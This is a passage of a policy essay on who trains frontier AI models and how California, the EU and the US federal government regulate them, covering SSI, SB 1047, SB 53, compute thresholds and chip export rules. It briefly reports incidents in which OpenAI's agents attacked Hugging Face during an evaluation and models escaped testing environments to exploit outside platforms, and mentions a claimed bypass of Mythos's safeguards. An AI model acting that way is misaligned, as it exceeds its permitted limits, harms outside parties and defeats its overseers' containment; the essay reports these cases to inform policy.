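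Apple is different because it has more than two billion devices in use, and it would pass the threshold in the first row if a quarter of them sent one request a day. The number of requests hardly matters to its choice, though, because Apple runs the models itself and reportedly pays Google a yearly fee. Its running costs are therefore much the same whether it licenses a model or trains one. The useful comparison is between Google's fee and the yearly cost of developing an equally good model. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. If these estimates and the reported fee are roughly right, Apple is paying much less than it would cost to develop such a model itself.

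The calculation also assumes that a company with enough money can build a model as good as the supplier's. Apple's trouble with Siri is a reason to doubt this.

It also treats the supplier's fee as fixed. A supplier can raise its price when the contract ends, and a customer that has let its training team go can't credibly threaten to build a replacement. Apple has some protection because Google needs it too. Evidence in an American antitrust case showed that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, roughly 20 times the reported fee for Gemini. 01.AI has three suppliers instead of one, and none of them can take back a model 01.AI has already downloaded. But they can stop giving away new models, and DeepSeek is already delaying some.

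Usage data can also make owning a model more valuable than the formula suggests. A company that runs a popular model can see which requests the model handles badly and use them to train the next one. Apple and 01.AI have both given up much of this advantage to protect privacy, since Apple promises not to keep requests and 01.AI's software leaves the data with its customers.

The short life of a frontier model weakens the case for owning one. Sutskever told Patel that when one company makes an advance, others scramble to produce something similar and then push prices down. An owner therefore has to replace its model sooner and saves less money on each request in the meantime.

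### Safe Superintelligence promises no products

By this reasoning, SSI should never have trained a model, since it has no customers and is not yet seeking any. Sutskever, whose part in Altman's dismissal had made him famous outside the field, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple, according to Hetzner (2024).

Safe Superintelligence's founders promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" in their founding statement. They thought a company without product cycles could protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company would "not do anything else" until it had built this product, GZERO Media reported. By "safe" he meant safe in the sense of nuclear safety, not the moderation of offensive content.

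Sutskever's fear of what powerful AI could do led him away from applications. Anthropic's leaders have a similar fear, but they sell products to pay for research. Aguirre, who also fears superintelligence, would build tools instead. A safety motive alone doesn't determine a company's strategy, because people who share it disagree about whether commerce corrupts safety work or pays for it.

The founders planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, a pace that an accelerationist could support. Their investors include Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz.

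Investors have given SSI a great deal of money for this promise. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* lists three rounds of funding:

- $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion
- $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion
- $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026, at an undisclosed valuation

Nvidia didn't announce how much it invested. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026) attributes the $5 billion figure to Bloomberg, the Financial Times and other outlets. If that figure is correct, SSI has raised a total of about $160 million for each of its roughly 50 employees. Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025. Sutskever refused, but Gross left to join Meta.

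### Sutskever's second thoughts

In his interview with Patel, Sutskever questioned both the industry's strategy and his own. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He said companies had loved scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest. They knew that more data and computing power would produce a better model, whereas nobody can promise that a researcher will have a good idea. But text for pre-training was running out, and he didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He expected a return to research, "just with big computers."

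His main technical reason was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and will probably have the better career. He argued that training models like the first student could explain why they do brilliantly on tests and then make basic mistakes at work. He expected today's methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and thought that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

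The methods hadn't petered out by December 2026, and agents had become much better at the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. That progress counts somewhat against his emphasis on the gap between tests and useful work, but it doesn't refute him, because he expected improvement to continue for a while and gave a wide range of dates.

Sutskever also argued that SSI could compete with far less money than its rivals, because they spend much of theirs on inference, sales staff and product features. New ideas often need little computing power at first. The researchers who developed the transformer, the design behind modern language models, used no more than 64 chips for any experiment. Patel objected that OpenAI's yearly spending on experiments alone exceeded the $3 billion SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that larger companies split their computing power among many projects.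 His argument is convincing for testing a new idea, but he conceded that more computing power helps a company build the very best system.

In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that SSI's computing power would grow tenfold, a move that is less surprising given Sutskever's concession. The announcement quoted him as saying that the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up." Dina (2026) gives the timetable as 12 months. Sutskever thought that companies were scaling the wrong thing, but he had never said that scale was useless, and he now believes he has something better to scale.

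He was less sure about withholding products. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe." He still saw merit in avoiding the "rat race" of the market. But the work might take a long time, and he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually, because people can't prepare for something they can't imagine. He thought seeing powerful AI in action would persuade them better than any essay about it. Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system had become safer mostly because people used them, found the faults and fixed them.

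Sutskever replied that he would release even a superintelligence in stages. A staged release wouldn't fully answer Patel's point, because the public would still get no practice with weaker systems from SSI, and users would find the first faults in a very powerful one. Other companies' products give the public some practice, but their faults may differ from those of SSI's system if SSI's technical approach is as different as Sutskever says.

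SSI had released no model, product or paper by late November 2026, although an investor had claimed in August that a launch was days away. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some backers were thought to be pressing for signs of a product. FutureSearch estimates a 40% chance that SSI will publish nothing before the end of 2028. Until it publishes something, outsiders can't check its promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities.

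## California's laws on large models and the argument for regulating uses

Safe Superintelligence has no product or customers, so a law about how people use AI wouldn't apply to it, but a law about training very large models could. Legislators have to choose between these two designs or combine them. A model-based law covers developers of very large or capable models, and its duties can start before anyone uses the model. A use-based law covers anyone who uses AI for a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants, regardless of the model's size.

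### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the best-known American bill to regulate AI models rather than their uses. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further on new data, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

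In 2024 the bill's compute and cost thresholds were fairly close to each other. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. At $1 an hour, the same training run would cost about $69 million, which is below the cost threshold, so the bill wouldn't cover it. The cost threshold reassured start-ups, but an equally powerful model could fall outside the bill once chips became cheaper.

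A developer's duties would have begun before training. It would have had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse
- be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled
- write a safety protocol describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown, and publish a redacted version

The developer could not have released the model, or used it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm." Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. From 2026 the developer would also have needed a yearly outside audit. The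 state attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

The bill's shutdown duty didn't cover copies of Llama that other people had downloaded, which Meta couldn't switch off. But before a release, Meta would have had to judge whether those copies could cause critical harm, and it couldn't have recalled them if it judged wrongly.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Most of these positions fit the boomer and doomer labels, but they don't fit the commercial explanation The Economist offered in 2023, in which early leaders with proprietary models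 welcome rules that burden smaller rivals. Google and OpenAI were such leaders, but they opposed the bill, which exempted almost every start-up.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

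The point about small models supports a wider law, while the point about basic functions supports a narrower one. Wiener complained in a California State Senate press release that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two objections are compatible for someone who wants rules based on use, since such rules would cover a small model that approves loans but not a large one that writes birthday cards.

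The objection about basic functions misdescribes the bill, though. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the bill's test was whether a model was safe to release in general, and that a developer that passed could offer the model for any function. He pointed out that a law based on functions is the kind that would burden basic ones.

A California State Assembly analysis quotes Newsom as agreeing with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also signed 17 narrower AI bills that year, according to KQED. SB 1047's sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development, according to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

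### The argument for regulating applications

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, were the best-known advocates of regulating uses instead. In June 2024, Ng compared a model to an electric motor in his newsletter, The Batch. The same motor can go in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that if the law held motor makers responsible for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. He concluded that legislators should regulate applications, such as the blender and the bomb, rather than the motor.

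The argument for regulating uses relies on the claim that those who deploy a model know things about its risks that its developer doesn't. A hospital knows which patients its diagnostic tool will see and what happens if the tool is wrong, while the company that trained the underlying model doesn't. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar point in 2024, using fraudulent emails as an example. An email asking an employee to open an attachment is harmless if the attachment is a timetable and harmful if it is malware, and a model that writes only the email can't distinguish the two cases.

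LeCun stressed the effect on research and open models. He warned that developers would stop building technology if the law made them liable for the misuse of other people's products. He also thought fears of catastrophe from language models were absurd because the models were still less intelligent than a cat. Someone who shares that view sees little reason to regulate a model before anyone uses it.

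Ng is largely right about harms such as biased hiring or a wrong diagnosis, since most of the risk depends on how the AI is used. His argument is much weaker when users intend harm. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon won't comply with rules about using AI, so AI regulation can prevent the attack only by influencing the developer.

Some dangers also arise before there is any use to regulate. A thief can steal a model's parameters before the model is released, and a model can do damage while its developer is testing it. SB 1047's list of possible safety incidents included the theft or "escape" of a model's parameters and autonomous behavior that no user had requested.

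In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR found in its August 2026 "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" that about 700 agents joined the attack. No customer had deployed the agents, and a law regulating uses such as hiring, lending or medicine wouldn't have applied.

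Supporters of use-based rules can answer that general laws still applied. White (2026) reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI for failing to secure and monitor its models during testing and insists that existing laws cover new technology. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, which may be acceptable for a break-in but not for a pandemic.

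### SB 53 asks for disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked for advice from a group of researchers whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), the group agreed with Newsom that size alone was a poor way to choose which models to regulate (TechRepublic, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*). Ng's company DeepLearning.AI pointed out in *California Reframes AI Regulations* that the group still concentrated on frontier models rather than applications. The group recommended that companies disclose more about their models and that the law require them to report harmful incidents.

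Wiener turned much of this advice into SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped the threshold of $100 million in training costs. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The California Legislature also required them to send summaries to the state of any assessments of such risks from their internal use of a model. This duty partly answers the objection that danger can arise before release.

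SB 1047 would have forbidden a company from releasing a model if it found a serious risk. SB 53 instead requires a developer to explain "whether and how" it manages catastrophic risks, but sets no standard for the explanation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Companies normally have 15 days to report a critical incident. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 had lost liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

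*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this design as a way to deal with uncertainty. Legislatures may entrench useless rules if they act too early, but may act too late if they wait, so SB 53 requires companies to produce evidence that later laws can use. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The weakness is that the state has to recognise the important evidence when it appears. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it was unclear whether SB 53 required a report when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Much of what Californians know about the year's loss-of-control incidents comes from voluntary company reports.

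SSI also shows a gap in SB 53. A company with billions of dollars in funding and no revenue could train a model above the threshold and still avoid the law's heaviest duties.

### The EU regulates both models and uses

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates both uses and models. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, including decisions about jobs, education and credit. It also sets requirements for general-purpose models, with extra ones for models that pose "systemic risk." The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities.

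Suppose a bank uses a frontier model to decide who gets a loan. The model's developer has to evaluate and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Because credit scoring is a high-risk use, the bank has to keep a person in charge of the system and monitor how it works. If the bank switches to a much smaller model, its duties stay the same, but that model's developer doesn't have the extra duties for systemic risk.

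The EU has found rules on uses harder to introduce than rules on models. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk uses, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". Rules for uses such as hiring and credit moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

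One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. Rules for frontier models apply to a small number of developers, while those for uses can apply to thousands of banks, employers and manufacturers, each of which needs to know what compliance means in its own industry. Regulating uses, as Ng proposes, therefore isn't necessarily lighter regulation, though supporters often present it that way. Such rules can take effect quickly when the use is narrow and clearly harmful. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, and the ban took effect within five months.

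### Which models cross the thresholds

A compute threshold is useful only if it picks out the models that legislators worry about. The table uses the 6ND rule (six FLOP × N parameters × D training tokens) to show which models cross 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. For a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those. The first three rows use the developers' figures, and the last is hypothetical.

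| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Hypothetical model | 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

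DeepSeek-V3 is under the EU's threshold, but using its total of 671 billion parameters in the formula gives 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is over it.

Caputo (2025) estimated in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that leading models were trained on around 15 trillion tokens. With that much text, a model crosses 10²⁵ training operations at about 111 billion active parameters and 10²⁶ at about 1.1 trillion. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, had crossed the higher threshold when SB 53 passed. DeepSeek's latest models hadn't, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models.

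Caputo argues that the compute thresholds depend on what he calls the pretraining paradigm, in which developers improve models mainly by training larger ones on more text. While developers worked this way, compute was a convenient trigger because regulators could measure it, use it to roughly predict what a training run would produce, and limit the burden to a few rich companies. If developers improve their models in other ways, a fixed threshold will cover some fairly harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

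Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's abilities with little extra compute. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from V3, and reported in Nature in 2025 that this took about 147,000 chip-hours, around 5% of what V3 had needed. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, V3 solved 39.2% of the problems and R1 solved 79.8%. If total compute also rose by about 5%, R1 took roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold.

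SB 53 includes the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a model's total. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in "cumulative compute", although Caputo thought the phrase would have to be interpreted broadly to cover reasoning models. The main problem is that a FLOP used for reinforcement learning may raise a model's ability much more than one used for predicting text, so two models with the same total can differ greatly in ability.

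Distillation moves ability from a large model into a small one. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens takes about 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens written by a stronger model adds only 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 0.1% of that. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers, and it then solved 55.5% of the AIME problems, more than the much larger V3.

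SB 1047 would have covered modified copies of a large model, but a distilled model isn't a copy. It has its own parameters and learned only from the stronger model's answers. A threshold that covers the stronger model still helps, because regulators can require that model's developer to make large-scale distillation harder. This won't work if the developer is abroad or has already published the parameters.

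Longer inference doesn't change a model's training compute. A model uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so one with 100 billion active parameters uses 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 500-token answer and 10¹⁶ if it reasons for 50,000 tokens first. The longer reasoning may let it solve much harder problems, but the law treats the model the same way in both cases. Simply adding inference compute to the total wouldn't work, because a popular chatbot would then seem more dangerous than a rarely used model for designing viruses.

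Thresholds still have some use despite these objections, because a developer can calculate training compute before training starts but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Reinforcement learning and long inference also need a lot of chips at the frontier, so it still makes sense to look at the richest companies first. A threshold works better as a reason to examine a model than as evidence that the model is dangerous. California will review its threshold every year from 2027.

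### Shutdown orders and a cap on self-improvement

Two years after his veto, Newsom revived several of the ideas he had rejected. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and reconsider a "kill switch," according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reported that the order asked experts to consider a shutoff but didn't require one.

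The experts' advice went into a state report on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set minimum safety standards instead of leaving them to the companies. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and it could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

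Newsom's office justified the change by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. These incidents happened before or apart from ordinary use, so the recommendations are closer to Wiener's position in 2024 than to Newsom's. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The report goes further and would let the state order a shutdown. Such an order can stop a model on its developer's computers, but not a stolen copy or one that people have already downloaded.

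Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) | AB 1 (introduced in December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
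| Training compute | Over 10²⁶, and over $100 million in cost | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ |
| Strongest duties apply to | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier research |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None required | State-assigned evaluators inside companies |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 24 hours |

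The lower threshold comes from *RTFB* by Mowshowitz (2026), who strongly supports the bill. If algorithms improve at the rate Aschenbrenner estimated, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about two years of progress, roughly the time since SB 1047. AB 1 would cover Llama 3.1 405B but still miss DeepSeek-V3.

Using research spending as a trigger may matter more than the new number. A company can't avoid the trigger by shifting effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The trigger would also cover a developer like SSI, which spends heavily and sells nothing, if it trains a large enough model. AB 1 also requires a risk assessment before a company uses a frontier model internally, so the duty no longer depends on a release.

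State senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced the same day, takes up the report's idea of a cap by limiting the share of computing power that frontier companies can devote to AI research and development. It could also lead to limits on how fast capabilities grow. Mowshowitz endorses it as well, although he says he wouldn't have supported such a bill a year earlier. At OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, employee Jason Wolfe supported both bills, while a colleague known online as Roon liked AB 1 but worried about caps based on shares of compute.

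Roon's worry is reasonable. Suppose the cap is 10%. A company with one million chips can use 100,000 of them for AI research, and if it buys another million it can use 200,000. The cap would therefore favour companies with the largest data centers, and it wouldn't stop research from growing unless the state also used its power to limit the speed of progress. The company would most likely use the other 1.8 million chips to serve customers, so a bill meant to prevent a loss of control would push companies from building better models towards selling the ones they have. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal law would preempt state rules on model development for three years, so Congress could still block both California bills.

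## United States federal policy from 2022 to 2026

Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI by December 2026, so presidents made most federal AI policy through executive orders, export rules and agreements with companies. Joe Biden and Donald Trump both wanted the United States to beat China, but they defined winning differently. Biden's officials increasingly saw a race to AGI and tried to deny China the chips it needed to compete. Trump's advisers wanted the world to use American technology, which gave them a reason to sell chips and oppose regulation. Trump's administration had promised to leave the industry alone, but in 2026 it started deciding who could use new models because one was very good at hacking.

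### Biden: keeping China behind

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Officials publicly cited weapons and surveillance, but Transformer reports that concern about AGI was also part of the motive. After ChatGPT, key officials came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give the first country to build it lasting dominance.

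The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processed, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule included this second threshold because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection threshold, and Nvidia designed the H20, which was slower at arithmetic.

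| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | Score (threshold 4,800) | Connection speed | Licence needed for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | From 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | From 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | From April 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | From its launch |

The H20 has a lot of fast memory, which makes it good at inference. Selling it seemed safe while developers improved models mainly by training them on more text. It became less safe as they turned to reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which both rely heavily on inference.

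Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about the training run, the protection of the parameters and the results of safety tests. Owners of clusters that could do more than 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach 10²⁶ in about 12 days at full speed, also had to report them. The order didn't let officials stop a release. Only a few models had exceeded 10²⁶ operations even by September 2025, eight months after Trump revoked the order, so the order can't have burdened many companies.

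In its last week, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries outside a group of close allies and required licences to export the parameters of the most powerful closed models. The rule makes sense only if the location of the largest training clusters matters a great deal. Trump's Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

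### Trump: selling the American stack

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right to do so, because the order had hampered American companies without any sign that China would do the same. Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong," according to Transformer. If AGI is not near, a government can't win by reaching it first, and market share is a reasonable alternative measure of success.

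The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 followed this view. It called for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centers and more use of AI in government. The day the plan was released, Trump signed an order to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications. In the order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, he called AI a foundational technology that would shape growth and security for decades. The plan also had some of Biden's caution. It recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks and find ways to check where exported chips end up.

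### Why the two views imply different chip policies

People who believe in a race to AGI oppose selling chips to China because a rival could use them to train its models, and they think a lead of a few months could become permanent. They consider this more important than Nvidia's lost sales. People who measure victory by market share favor the sales because Nvidia earns money for research, Chinese developers keep writing software for its chips, and Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, loses a customer. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. Nvidia agreed with him, while Dario Amodei wanted tighter export controls.

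The dispute is partly about facts. Sacks's argument works only if sales keep China dependent on American chips. Beijing limited purchases of the H200 to protect its own chipmakers, which counts against him because it suggests that China probably intends to become independent whatever Washington does. But the limits also meant that allowing exports helped Chinese laboratories less than supporters of the controls feared.

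The administration didn't follow either view consistently:

- In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.
- In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue.
- In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, more than six times as fast as the H20 by the measure in the table, in return for 25%.
- In November 2026 a new rule required licences for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access".

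The November rule is the hardest to reconcile with Sacks's definition of winning. Earlier controls applied when a chip was exported, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Thailand or Malaysia without anyone sending one to China. People who want the world to use American hardware should welcome such rentals, since Chinese developers come to rely on chips that someone else owns and can switch off. To people worried about AGI, rentals are about as bad as sales. The rule therefore follows Biden's reasoning, less than a year after Trump agreed to sell China powerful chips directly. It came four months after the White House accused Moonshot of using restricted chips in Thailand, and it could slow Moonshot's releases considerably.

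### The campaign against state laws

Sacks and his allies also thought state regulation would slow American companies. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress through an executive order in December 2025.

A president can't cancel state laws by executive order, so Trump turned to lawsuits and the threat of lost funding. He told the Justice Department to form a group to challenge state AI laws in court, and he told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. States that kept such laws could lose some federal broadband funding. He also asked his advisers to draft a national law that would preempt state AI rules, except those on child safety.

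Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* relays a report that federal officials also urged Republican state politicians in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency. Supporters of preemption say they want one national standard, but no such standard existed to replace the rules these officials opposed.

### Lobbying and personal ties

The argument that America must beat China predates both policies. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. The data company Scale AI and the software company Palantir cited the same threat from China to argue for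 military spending on AI, and both won large defence contracts.

Transformer, which collected these examples, also found that OpenAI's proposals for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of policies ranging from data centers to looser copyright rules. Meta funded a group that ran advertisements about an AI race with China, and the group's chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China get ahead. Competition with China is a useful argument for lobbyists because it can support almost any policy. Officials under both Biden and Trump cited China to justify opposite policies on chips, first withholding them and then selling them.

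Both administrations had close ties to people who shared their views. Several officials behind the 2022 controls had overlapped at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded the Georgetown center, RAND, and a programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. It also had close links with Anthropic.

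On Trump's side, Sacks had been an executive at PayPal, which Peter Thiel co-founded, and had invested in Palantir, Meta and xAI. Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, came from Scale AI. Thiel gave $15 million to support JD Vance's Senate campaign in 2022. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

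These ties show who had access to officials, but not whether that access changed officials' minds. Presidents also appoint people because they already agree with them. Much of the money on Biden's side was philanthropic, while much of the money on Trump's side came from people who owned shares in the industry, though Anthropic also stood to gain from policies its friends in government supported. Transformer has a stake too, having disclosed that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving.

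### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave access only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives. OpenAI soon offered a similar model on similar terms. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reported that by early May the team was close to adopting many of Biden's policies.

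Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May that would have let developers voluntarily show the government their most powerful models up to 90 days before release. He canceled the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that Sacks, who had left his White House post, had phoned him that morning to warn that voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead. TechRound says Elon Musk and Zuckerberg called too. One source dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted."

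The objection about delay had some merit. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, a 90-day window would have left the government with about six models under review at any time, compared with two for a 30-day window. Ninety days is also roughly the lead that the best public American models had over Chinese open-weight ones at the end of 2026. But a review delays sales more than progress, because a company can keep training its next model during it. The review was also voluntary, so a company that found 90 days too long could have declined to take part.

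Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, with the window cut to 30 days. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models," using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Companies could then offer those models for review and help the government choose "trusted partners" for early access. Trump stated that the order didn't authorize mandatory licensing.

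CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that accelerationists still dominated the White House. Most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, so the order mainly involved more agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that Trump hadn't defined which models the order covered, and that the review would not cover any developer that refused to join.

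### Deciding who could use new models

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models to anyone abroad, or to any foreigner in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this included Anthropic's foreign employees. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have got around Mythos's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China or Russia might use the models, Reuters reported.

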